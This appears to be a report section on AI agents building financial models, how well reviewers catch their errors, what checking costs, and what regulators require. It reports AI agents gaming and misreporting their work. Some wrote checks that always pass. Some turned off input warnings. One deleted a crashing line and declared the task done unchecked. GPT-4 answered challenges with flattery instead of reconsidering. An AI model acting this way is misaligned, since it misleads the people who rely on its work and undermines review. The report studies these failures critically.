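Other checks work as written but can't catch errors. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. Many agents also added rules to restrict what users could type into input cells, but turned off the error warnings, so the cells accepted any value.

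Agents also skip checks that would have caught their errors. When GPT-5.4 was making a slide about Zoom, its program crashed on a command that doesn't exist. The agent deleted the offending line and declared the task complete without checking the slide, which scored 11 out of 100. Lau and colleagues report that in 41% of the coded failures they analysed, the agent likewise invented a command, made a superficial fix and didn't check the output.

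Even good internal checks can't catch the misreadings that cause most of the stronger agents' errors, because the checks use the same misread figures. If an agent counts every salary twice, payroll in the income statement will still match payroll in the cash flow statement. Comparing payroll with a figure from outside the model, such as the previous year's payroll, would expose the mistake. Fable 5.1 was the most likely to make such comparisons. It tested results such as profit margins and debt payments against ranges it treated as plausible, though it sometimes derived the ranges from the model's own inputs. GPT-6 Astra compared its results only with other figures in the same workbook or with generic limits, and often stated that it had no external benchmark. It still had the highest pass rate, because an outside comparison is a third-level criterion and a workbook can fail three of those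 and still pass.

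## Whether reviewers catch the errors and what checking costs

An agent's own checks rarely expose a misread instruction, so someone else has to review the workbook. Relying on human review assumes that people can catch the remaining errors for less than the agent saves. Researchers had measured how many mistakes people make in spreadsheets, and how many of those mistakes a reviewer finds, long before agents could build financial models.

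### Errors in spreadsheets that people built

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets working alone. They made mistakes in 3.9% of cells on average. Even a low error rate per cell can make a final result unreliable, because the result is right only if every cell it depends on is right. If mistakes are independent, a result that depends on 25 cells will be wrong 63% of the time (1 − 0.961²⁵), and one that depends on 100 cells will be wrong 98% of the time.

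Spreadsheets in everyday use are not much better. Panko counts 85 spreadsheets that auditors inspected intensively, often for several days each, and the auditors found errors in 94% of them. The figure depends a lot on the inspection method. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), an earlier count of 367 spreadsheets, reports that auditors found errors in only 24%, but many of those auditors used techniques that would miss most errors.

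Many of these errors do no harm. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and reviewed every suspicious formula with the person who built it. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The other 16 had 117 errors, of which 47 did not affect any result, often because the wrong cell contained the same value as the right one. Most of the rest changed a result by less than 10%, but four changed a result by more than 100%, and the largest error was over $100 million. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two heads of spreadsheet auditing practices independently gave Panko data suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper".

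Banks and their advisers also miss human mistakes. Poeltl and colleagues recount that when Barclays bought assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, it bought 179 more than it intended because of a junior associate's spreadsheet. They blame the spreadsheet's lack of clarity, not its calculations, so checking the arithmetic might not have helped. A bank that rejects agents because they make mistakes should therefore compare their error rate with that of its analysts, which it probably doesn't know.

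### How many errors a reviewer finds

People are much worse at finding mistakes in a spreadsheet than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, reviewers found an average of 60% of the errors, according to Panko. Galletta and colleagues found in 1993 that people with more spreadsheet experience reviewed faster but didn't find more errors. In a later experiment by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. None found all 14, and more than 40% missed even the simplest errors.

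Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) had students look for 97 mistakes that other business students had made while forecasting a company's income. The reviewers found 54 of them (56%), including 69% of the errors in carrying out a sound plan but only 48% of the errors in the plan itself.

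That matters for agents because the stronger ones mostly go wrong by misreading the request or failing to apply standard practice. On MBABench-2.0, the most accurate agent gave at least one wrong answer on 41% of tasks of medium difficulty or above. If each of those workbooks contained one error and reviewers caught 48% of the errors, 21% of all the workbooks would still be wrong after review. An experienced banker should do better than a business student, but would have to catch nearly nine in ten of the errors to cut that figure to 5%.

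Ordinary checking software may not help much with this kind of mistake. Aurigemma and Panko ran Excel's built-in error checker and a commercial tool on the students' spreadsheets, and the tools usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities. In an earlier audit of 50 business spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found about 80% of the errors with software, mostly with maps of each sheet's formulas, which the students didn't use. Aurigemma and Panko suspect Powell's team missed many planning errors, since the team spent only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and hadn't talked to its author.

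Teams of reviewers find more errors than individuals but still miss many. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes an experiment with software code in which individuals found 23% of the planted errors and teams of three found 44%. If three people missed errors independently, they would find 54% between them (1 − 0.77³). The shortfall may come partly from the way teams work, but it also suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. For spreadsheets, *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that individuals find 50% to 60% of errors and teams find up to 80%.

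### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

Reviewers may check an agent's work less carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Both conditions are plausible in a bank, where correcting a financial model can mean hours of rebuilding and the reviewer may have chosen to use the agent.

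Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than such experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and the other studies that did this found much weaker evidence of the bias. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Those workers had little reason to check carefully, whereas an analyst's reputation depends on the model being right.

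Even motivated professionals miss many errors. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight data analyses by a language model. They warned the participants about mistakes in every task and offered a bonus to the three who did best. Everyone missed some of the serious flaws, and there was no flaw that everyone found. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. When the researchers set out the model's method as a list of steps, eight of nine new participants noticed. The samples are tiny and the participants saw only written explanations, but the result suggests that how an agent presents its work can affect how many errors a reviewer catches.

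AI can even leave skilled people worse off than if they had worked alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the groups' speed and accuracy:

| | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

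The consultants with GPT-4 could have checked its reasoning and rejected it, but many evidently didn't. The group that had learned about prompting was the fastest and the least accurate. GPT-4 is a very old model and a current one might solve the problem, but better models still do some tasks badly, and users may find those tasks harder to recognise.

Asking the model to defend its answer is a poor substitute for checking it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 tended to give more supporting statistics, then apologies and flattery, without changing its conclusion. Powell and colleagues could settle their doubts about a spreadsheet by talking to its author, and fewer than a third of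 the 381 issues they raised turned out to be errors. Someone reviewing an agent's work may have to go back to the filings instead.

### Reviewers who reject good work

Reviewers can also overrule an agent that was right. In the most relevant experiment, auditors assessed a discount rate that a company's managers had proposed. According to the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist told the auditors so. The researchers varied how much the specialist had relied on AI but kept the conclusion the same. They also asked some auditors to write beforehand about their weakest skills, which often included digital ones. Gies Business (2026) reports that auditors who felt threatened about their skills became defensive and gave less weight to good advice that drew on AI. In practice, they could end up accepting an overly favorable valuation.

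Two experiments outside finance measured how much such distrust can reduce accuracy. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful, with help from a model that was right about 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's advice was 85% accurate. When they worried about how they would look, they followed it less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points to 78.2%. When they overrode the AI, their answers were right only about a quarter of the time.

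These results don't mean that a bank should tell reviewers to defer to the agent. A person listening to a statement can't look up whether it's a lie, but a reviewer can compare last year's revenue with the company's filing and be certain. A reviewer's changes are more likely to do harm when there is no record to check, as with a discount rate or a sales forecast. Changing one of these on instinct may make the valuation worse, particularly if the agent's assumptions are already as good as a junior analyst's.

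There is still little direct evidence on whether accountants and bankers catch AI agents' errors. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether automation makes auditors less motivated and their judgement worse, but they report no results. None of the finance benchmarks measured how many of an agent's errors a professional finds in a normal review.

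### The hours that checking takes

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert would save by letting a model try a task, reviewing the result, and redoing the work if it wasn't good enough. The same approach adds review and repair to the earlier calculation for FrontierFinance:

expected hours = agent's time + review + p × rebuild + (1 − p) × repair

Here p is the share of workbooks that need a rebuild, which is 0.2 for GPT-5.4 and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. As before, a rebuild takes 18.3 hours. The review time is an assumption based on the roughly 2.5 hours that Krumdick and colleagues' graders needed.

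| Hours per workbook | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's time | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Review | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rebuilding, on average | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| Total before repairs | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Longest average repair that still saves time | 14.0 | 10.3 |

For GPT-5.4, the total is 7.1 hours plus 0.8 times the average repair time, which is less than 18.3 hours if the average repair takes under about 14 hours. If repairs took five hours, the bank would save about seven hours per workbook with GPT-5.4 and two with Opus 4.6.

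The rebuild rates are very uncertain because they come from only ten tasks. GPT-5.4 had two rebuilds in ten, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3% to 56%. Even at 56%, using GPT-5.4 would save time if repairs took less than about ten hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 26% to 88%, and at 88% the bank would lose time by using it, however quick the repairs were.

The professionals' 18.3 hours may also be too high. If we instead use the 12.5 hours that the benchmark's designers expected, the longest worthwhile repair falls to about 8 hours for GPT-5.4 and 4.5 hours for Opus 4.6.

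A 2.5-hour review is quite light. Lijo points out that reviewing a GDPval task took 109 minutes, or 27% of the 404 minutes an expert needed to do the task. The same share of the 18.3 hours an analyst needs to build a workbook is almost five hours. Aurigemma and Panko report that commercial spreadsheet inspections take from 25 hours to several hundred. Even a 25-hour inspection of GPT-5.4's workbook would take longer than an analyst needs to build one.

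But a bank that needs such an inspection would want one for the analyst's model too. The calculation so far includes no review of the analyst's work, which biases it against the agent. If the analyst's workbook gets the same 2.5-hour review, has a one-in-ten chance of needing a rebuild, as the graders found, and otherwise needs three hours of repairs, it takes an average of 18.3 + 2.5 + 0.1 × 18.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 25.3 hours. GPT-5.4's workbook, with five hours of repairs, takes 11.1 hours. The agent would save the bank 14.2 hours, and would still save time if its workbook took six times as long to review as the analyst's.

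On hours alone, then, the checking premise looks sound for an agent like GPT-5.4, and newer agents probably need fewer rebuilds.

### The cost of the errors that get through

The formula assumes that the review finds everything. If it doesn't, a bank can appear to save time by checking less. Lijo therefore proposes measuring the errors left in the finished work alongside the hours, and calculating how costly an error would have to be to cancel out the saving:

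break-even cost of an error = hours saved per task / extra errors per task

Suppose that, after review, agents' workbooks contain ten more serious errors per 100 than analysts' workbooks. With 14.2 hours saved per workbook, using the agent breaks even if each extra error costs the equivalent of 14.2 / 0.10 = 142 hours of analyst time, or roughly $7,000 at the median American analyst's wage of about $49 an hour. Bankers earn more and the figure leaves out overheads, but even $70,000 is small compared with the damage that a wrong purchase price could do. For work that informs a large deal, a small difference in missed errors therefore matters far more than the hours saved.

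That difference could favor either the agents or the juniors. Agents may leave fewer errors than tired juniors do, in which case the bank saves time and gets better models. To find out, researchers would have to audit finished, reviewed models from both without knowing which had built each one. None of the finance benchmarks has done this, so the claim that reviewers catch the errors remains unproven.

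Better agents may reduce the number of missed errors less than one would hope. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a sensible reviewer continues until the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute's work. With a better agent, the reviewer reaches that point sooner but stops at the same remaining risk. In one example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to fix, and 600 to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Checking is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of a remaining error falls below 0.85%.

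A reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times as reliable as it is stops checking too early. In the same example, this saves about 12 minutes per task but lets through ten times as many errors, provided the agent's true error rate is above 8.5%. If only review time were measured, the overconfident reviewer would appear more productive.

A bank could skip the review if it knew that an agent's error rate was below the threshold. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident of a rate below 0.85%, the bank would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors. At 2.5 hours each, the checking would take 880 hours, and the bank might have to repeat it for a new version of the agent.

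### Letting another AI do the review

An AI reviewer could cut these costs. BankerToolBench's automated judge, for instance, costs about 50 cents per task. By 2025, some models were already good at finding simple mistakes. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 models on a small spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, better than people usually do on such tests, while the weakest models found four.

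Older models had more trouble with longer and more realistic documents. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tested error detection in financial documents, GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 48%. F1 combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rarely raised false alarms about correct statements but often failed to identify and correct the errors in faulty ones. Current models are much more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of what they can find. However, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which includes debugging tasks, still found that insufficient inspection of the workbook was one of the two main reasons agents failed.

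Lijo's experiment shows that an AI reviewer can miss errors it is able to find. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent reviewed 40 short briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Twelve of the briefs contained a planted error. The agent could look up the correct numbers, but its instructions set a price for each lookup and each missed error. When Lijo told the agent the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12 errors. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually looked nothing up and missed nine.

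The agent corrected every error it looked up, so it missed the others only because it didn't check them. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment was small and tested one model following explicit prices, but a bank could easily cause the same problem by telling its AI reviewer that the drafts come from a highly reliable agent.

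A more basic problem is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose 40% of the agent's workbooks contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the type of error, 8% of the workbooks are still wrong after the review. But if half of the errors come from instructions that the reviewer misreads in the same way, it catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so 24% of the workbooks are still wrong. A person may also be less inclined to check these workbooks because the reviewer has approved them.

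Agents make some of the same mistakes. Seven of them got share capital wrong in the same way on MBABench-2.0, and a reviewing model that interpreted the question as they did would have approved the wrong figure. Models can also be poor judges of work by other models from the same company. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader, which used GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when it graded the more capable OpenAI models. A reviewing model from a different company might avoid some of this bias, but it may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

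Agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeated, with AI agents, an experiment in which many researchers had analysed the same financial data. The agents reached different results, largely because they disagreed about the same choices that people do. Having agents review one another's papers didn't remove the differences. Where the results converged, the agents seemed to be imitating the example papers they saw instead of working out which analysis was better.

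Adding an AI reviewer to human review can still be worth the small cost, especially for comparing figures with filings, where it has a record to check against. It is much less reliable at judging whether the first agent understood the request, and a bank with no analyst responsible for the work would depend on it for both tasks.

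## What human validation should consist of and who is responsible

Banks that use agents usually promise to keep "a human in the loop". This can mean that somebody spent a day trying to prove the workbook wrong, scrolled through it for two minutes, or only signed the covering letter. A client can't tell from the phrase which of these the bank did.

### Four kinds of human involvement

People use "human validation" for at least four activities: glancing over a deliverable, reviewing it, validating it independently, and accepting responsibility for it. These activities have very different effects, even on the same mistake.

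Suppose a bank uses an agent to value a company for a client, with the cash flow of 100 and growth of 2% from the earlier terminal value example. Shareholders require a return of 10%, and the company's debt costs 4% after tax. The shares have a market value of 1,000 and the company owes 500, so equity gets a weight of two-thirds and the WACC is 8%. But the agent took the value of equity from the balance sheet, which shows only 500 because it records what shareholders paid in and the profits the company kept. With equal weights, the WACC falls to 7%, which raises the company's value from 1,667 to 2,000 and the value of its shares from 1,167 to 1,500.

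Someone who skims the workbook will probably see nothing wrong, because a WACC of 7% is normal, the file is tidy and the checks pass.

A reviewer who follows the workbook's formulas will find that the WACC formula is correct and that the 500 of equity matches the annual report, and could approve both. Reviewers who start from the agent's method tend to ask whether the agent carried it out properly. To catch this mistake, the reviewer has to ask whether the equity figure should have come from the balance sheet.

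An independent validator works out a WACC from the share price before looking at the agent's figure, gets 8%, and then has to explain why the two differ. The validator must also be able to block the valuation's release. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge" and says reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. They don't necessarily need a separate department, since the guidance gives more weight to a review's rigour than to where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

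The managing director who signs the valuation accepts responsibility for it. Signing doesn't correct the 7%, but it means the director has to tell the client about the mistake and answer for it. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) makes accepting responsibility the final test for its staff, who should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". But a confident person could say that after only a glance at the work, and a junior analyst could validate the whole workbook without having a say in whether the bank sends it.

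Official terminology doesn't settle how thorough human review has to be. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC, an American bank regulator, uses "human-in-the-loop" for review and approval before anyone uses an output, and "human-on-the-loop" for active monitoring by someone able to intervene. A two-minute approval would satisfy the first definition.

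### A procedure in seven steps

Validation works best in a fixed order, starting before the reviewer has seen the agent's answer.

| Step | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the request and compare | Misread instructions, missing outputs | Instructions the reviewer misreads too |
| 2. Trace inputs to filings | Wrong years or units, invented figures | The right figure used for the wrong purpose |
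| 3. Test accounting identities and formulas | Broken links, hard-coded values, forced balances | Mistakes that affect both sides equally |
| 4. Recalculate key outputs independently | Wrong methods, wrong timing | Small errors, if the recalculation is rough |
| 5. Change inputs to extreme values | Inputs that don't feed the results, formulas that only work in the base case | Wrong inputs in a sound model |
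| 6. Challenge each main assumption | Implausible forecasts and discount rates | Reasonable assumptions that turn out wrong |
| 7. Record who approved what | Late changes, steps that nobody did | Anything the earlier steps missed |

A small three-statement model can illustrate the steps. A manager wants a 2027 forecast for a company whose existing business sells 1,000 a year. A new contract worth 200 a year starts on 1 July. Operating costs are 80% of sales, depreciation is 50, interest is 20 and tax is 20% of profit. At the end of the year, customers owe 20% of that year's sales. The company buys no equipment, repays no debt, pays no dividend and pays its own bills immediately. It starts the year with 100 in cash, 200 in unpaid customer bills, 500 of equipment, 400 of debt and 400 of equity.

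The planted error is that the agent counts a full year of the new contract instead of six months.

| 2027 | Correct | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Operating costs | 880 | 960 |
| Depreciation and interest | 70 | 70 |
| Tax | 30 | 34 |
| **Profit** | **120** | **136** |
| Cash | 250 | 246 |
| Unpaid customer bills | 220 | 240 |
| Equipment | 450 | 450 |
| **Total assets** | **920** | **936** |
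| Debt | 400 | 400 |
| Equity | 520 | 536 |
| **Debt and equity** | **920** | **936** |

Profit is 13% too high, but a lender who looked only at cash would not notice. Cash is almost right because the extra sales add 16 to profit and 20 to what customers owe.

Before opening the workbook, the reviewer restates the manager's request in writing, including "six months of the new contract". The reviewer can then easily see that the contract sales of 200 in the agent's list of assumptions don't match the request. Misreadings are the most common cause of wrong answers from the stronger agents, and they are easiest to catch at this stage. But if the reviewer had written only "include the new contract", this check would have missed the error.

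Tracing inputs to their sources can miss errors in how the model uses them. The annual value and start date match the contract, and the opening balances match the last annual report, so every input passes even though the agent ignored the start date after copying it correctly. The balance-sheet equity in the WACC example would pass for a similar reason. The reviewer should therefore check what the model uses each figure for as well as where it came from.

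*Testing identities and formulas.* These tests don't catch the contract error. Assets of 936 equal debt plus equity. Closing cash of 246 equals the opening 100 plus profit of 136 and depreciation of 50, minus the 40 increase in customers' unpaid bills. The sales formula adds the existing business to the contract and refers to the right cells. Leaving the interest payment out of the cash flow would have made the two sides of the balance sheet differ by 20, but the contract error changes both sides by the same amount.

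This step should also cover how the workbook is built. Schnoor's *Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI* lists 100 questions for reviewers, such as whether the file has hidden sheets or links to other files, and whether the balance sheet balances without an invented balancing figure. Most of the questions concern structure and method, so a reviewer could answer all 100 about this model and still miss the July start date.

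The reviewer recalculates profit independently, starting from a blank sheet. Sales are 1,000 + 200 × 6/12 = 1,100. A fifth of that, 220, remains after operating costs. Subtracting 70 for depreciation and interest leaves 150, and tax takes 30, so profit is 120. The agent's figure of 136 is 16 higher, which is exactly what another 100 of sales would add after costs and tax, so the reviewer knows to check the sales figure. A reviewer who used the agent's figure of 200 for contract sales would also get 136 and miss the error.

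Nobody can rebuild a workbook with 150,000 cells this way. The reviewer can instead estimate the few figures the client will rely on, for example with an annual version of a daily model. If the rough version is accurate to within 3%, the reviewer will be able to detect an error of 13% but not one of 1%.

The reviewer should also try extreme values. If the reviewer moves the start of the contract to 31 December, sales should fall to about 1,000, but they stay at 1,200, which shows that the date doesn't affect the forecast. Setting the contract's value to zero would not have exposed this error, because sales would have fallen to 1,000 as expected. The reviewer therefore has to test the dates as well as the amounts. One criterion in Poeltl and colleagues' rubric requires a single labelled date that drives every period in the model, so the reviewer can test the dates by changing one cell.

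Testing extreme inputs can also reveal missing warnings. In the valuation example, growth of 9% and a WACC of 8% would give a company value of −10,000. A sound model would reject those inputs or flag the result.

When challenging the assumptions, the reviewer finds a problem with the manager's rule that customers owe 20% of the year's sales. The rule implies that customers take 73 days to pay. By December, the new customer is receiving bills at the full rate of 200 a year, so if it also takes 73 days, it will owe 40, not 20. Cash would then be 230 instead of 250. The agent followed its instructions, so comparing its work with the request would never reveal this problem. The reviewer has to raise it with the manager.

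For a choice such as the discount rate, the reviewer should ask for the reason, look for evidence against it, and check how much the result changes under a reasonable alternative. If the reviewer would have used 8.5% and the agent used 8% with a good explanation, this is a disagreement, not an error. The person responsible for the valuation should decide which rate to use, and the client may deserve to see both results.

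The approval record should identify the exact version of the file, who did each step, which objections remain open, who approved the main assumptions, and who approved sending it. The record matters most when something changes late. If the manager moves the contract to 1 April the night before the meeting, the earlier approval no longer applies, and somebody has to repeat the tests the change could affect.

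### How much checking is enough

The full procedure would be wasteful for a list of companies that a banker wants to look at tomorrow. The OCC (2026), which supervises America's national banks, suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. It would classify uses of AI by those consequences, the authority the bank gives the AI and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

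How much validation an analyst's work needs depends mainly on who will rely on the number and whether the bank can take it back. An internal list might need only the first and third steps and a few traced figures. A valuation that a client will use to set a bid needs all seven steps, because nobody can withdraw the price after the deal closes.

Sampling saves time but often misses a single wrong number. Oregon's policy allows it for repetitive work, such as using AI to read scanned text, where a small error rate may be tolerable. If one of a workbook's 400 inputs is wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 at random has an 85% chance of missing it. If four are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is still 52%.

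A better approach is to check every input that strongly affects the result and sample the rest. The reviewer can find these inputs by changing each one by 10% and seeing how much the result moves. In the valuation example, raising the WACC from 8% to 8.8% cuts the company's value by 12%, while raising growth from 2% to 2.2% adds 3%. This test can't show that an input is right, but it shows which inputs would distort the result most if they were wrong.

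Deadlines will sometimes leave no time to finish validation. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank to use a model before validating it fully if the business need is urgent. Under the guidance, the bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations and tell the people who rely on the model about them. For a valuation, that could mean writing "discount rate not yet checked" beside the result. If the banker would be uncomfortable showing the client that note, it is probably better to delay the meeting.

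Reviewers also need to be able to do the work they check. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that they, too, lose practice when AI does the work. Schnoor, who runs the Financial Modeling Institute, recommends its accreditation exam as a remedy. Candidates have four hours to build a three-statement model from scratch. Schnoor has an obvious interest in selling the exam, but the reasoning is sound. A bank could achieve much the same by having its reviewers build a model by hand every few months.

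The bank could also test its reviewers by planting errors in some of the workbooks they review. Wrong valuation dates and balance-sheet weights in the WACC would work well because the results look reasonable. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be a far better measure of their checking than a count of completed approvals. Someone other than the reviewers must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that are missed before the workbook goes out.

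The agent can make all of this faster. Along with the workbook, it should supply:

- its own restatement of the request, with anything it found ambiguous
- a list of assumptions that separates those it received from those it chose, with a reason for each choice
- the document and page for every figure it took from a filing
- live formulas that are short enough for a person to follow
- a list of changes since the previous version

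The list of changes matters because agents make it easy for many people to alter a model. Kroll's *AI Agents in Excel* (2026) warns of undocumented changes and inconsistent logic as more people build models with them. Kroll sells model reviews, but the risk is plausible. The reviewer still has to open the sources, since a page number doesn't prove the figure is on that page.

### What the rules require

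Most of the relevant rules predate AI agents and regulate firms or individuals, so they don't clearly specify how a bank must check a workbook that an agent built.

For 15 years, the main American guidance on financial models at banks was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with the guidance that defines effective challenge. The new guidance calls for validation before a model's first use in most cases, but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and under its terms, failing to follow it won't in itself lead to criticism from supervisors.

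The guidance excludes the agent, but not necessarily the workbook it builds. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. A DCF with a WACC derived from market data arguably meets that definition, while the small forecast above probably doesn't. A bank could therefore have to decide whether to validate an agent-built DCF under this guidance.

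The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the same guidance, said that the agencies planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI. In November, the OCC published a separate framework for examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence," following a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no enforceable requirements but suggests that banks name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. The OCC prepared the document with AI's help and says that a human, whom it doesn't name, reviewed, edited and approved it.

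Investment banks that deal in securities also answer to FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to make its people comply with the rules. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) discusses how such duties apply to generative AI. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the practices FINRA describes, including keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, interprets the report to mean that FINRA expects some human oversight, adapted quality-control tests, or both, where a firm uses generative AI in its supervision. This does not require a person to recalculate every valuation.

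The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Analyst Certification, adopted in 2003, requires an equity research report to include the analyst's statement that it accurately reflects their personal views, and to disclose whether their pay was tied to those views. The analyst certifies only that the views are sincere, so one who honestly believed the 7% WACC could sign even if it was wrong. But someone who had never considered the valuation would have no personal view to certify, so a firm can't publish an agent's report without an analyst who has formed one. The regulation doesn't cover most of the models that bankers build for private deals.

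Britain's closest equivalent to the American model guidance is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It has been in force since May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the damage when they go wrong. The PRA also expects banks to make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live expectation "with enforcement bite", in contrast to the new American guidance.

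SS1/23 has no general exclusion for generative AI, and British regulators have been working out with banks how it applies. The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two sessions with 21 firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, has also relied on existing rules, including those that hold senior managers personally accountable. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), a lawyer complains that these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page published in November, addresses agents specifically.

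The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk, so the requirement doesn't apply to most analysts' work. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It doesn't cover an agent that values companies, models buyouts or tests whether a company can repay its bonds. But a bank that used the same agent to score applicants for personal loans would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

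Professional standards cover more of this work than the regulations do, but they bind only members, not every bank employee. CFA Institute's standards require members to have a reasonable and adequate basis for their analysis and to understand the assumptions and limitations of any model they rely on, though they needn't be experts in its technical details. An analyst who could only say that the agent calculated a figure would not meet that standard. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) recommends rigorous testing in its *Twenty Principles for Good Spreadsheet Practice*, with more for large, complex or critical workbooks.

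The Financial Modeling Institute's advice is the most specific to agents. In slides hosted by ICAEW, Schnoor writes that every agentic tool so far has taken shortcuts, written needlessly complicated formulas, given different answers to the same problem and been overconfident. One item on the checklist is whether the modeller kept a record of the prompts. This is useful advice from a practitioner, but it isn't a rule, and the slides have no data on how often the faults occur.

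### Who answers for an error

If the client overpays because of the 7% WACC, the client will complain to the bank. The bank might recover some money from the agent's supplier if their contract allows it, but that doesn't normally change what the bank owes its client. The agent can't lose a licence, pay damages or be held accountable by a regulator.

Inside the bank, several people may share the blame. The analyst approved weights taken from the balance sheet, the person who owns the agent may have introduced it without testing it on valuations, and the managing director sent the result. If the director gave the analyst 20 minutes to check a workbook that needed five hours, most of the responsibility belongs with the director, even though the analyst's name is on the checklist.

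A bank can misuse the practice of naming a reviewer by making a junior employee sign off on work without the time to check it or the authority to reject it. This gives the bank someone to blame but doesn't improve the valuation. Whoever accepts responsibility should therefore control the deadline and the resources for checking. The reviewer should answer for the steps in the record, and the senior person for deciding that those steps were enough.

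### Must a person check every deliverable?

Schnoor argues that a person will always have to take responsibility for the work. Airliners have been able to fly themselves for decades, yet they still carry two trained pilots to handle unusual situations and to be accountable. Directors at a presentation likewise want someone who understands the model and can explain it. This is a good argument for having a person who can defend the 8% WACC, but a weaker one for having a person inspect every cell, because pilots don't recalculate every adjustment the autopilot makes.

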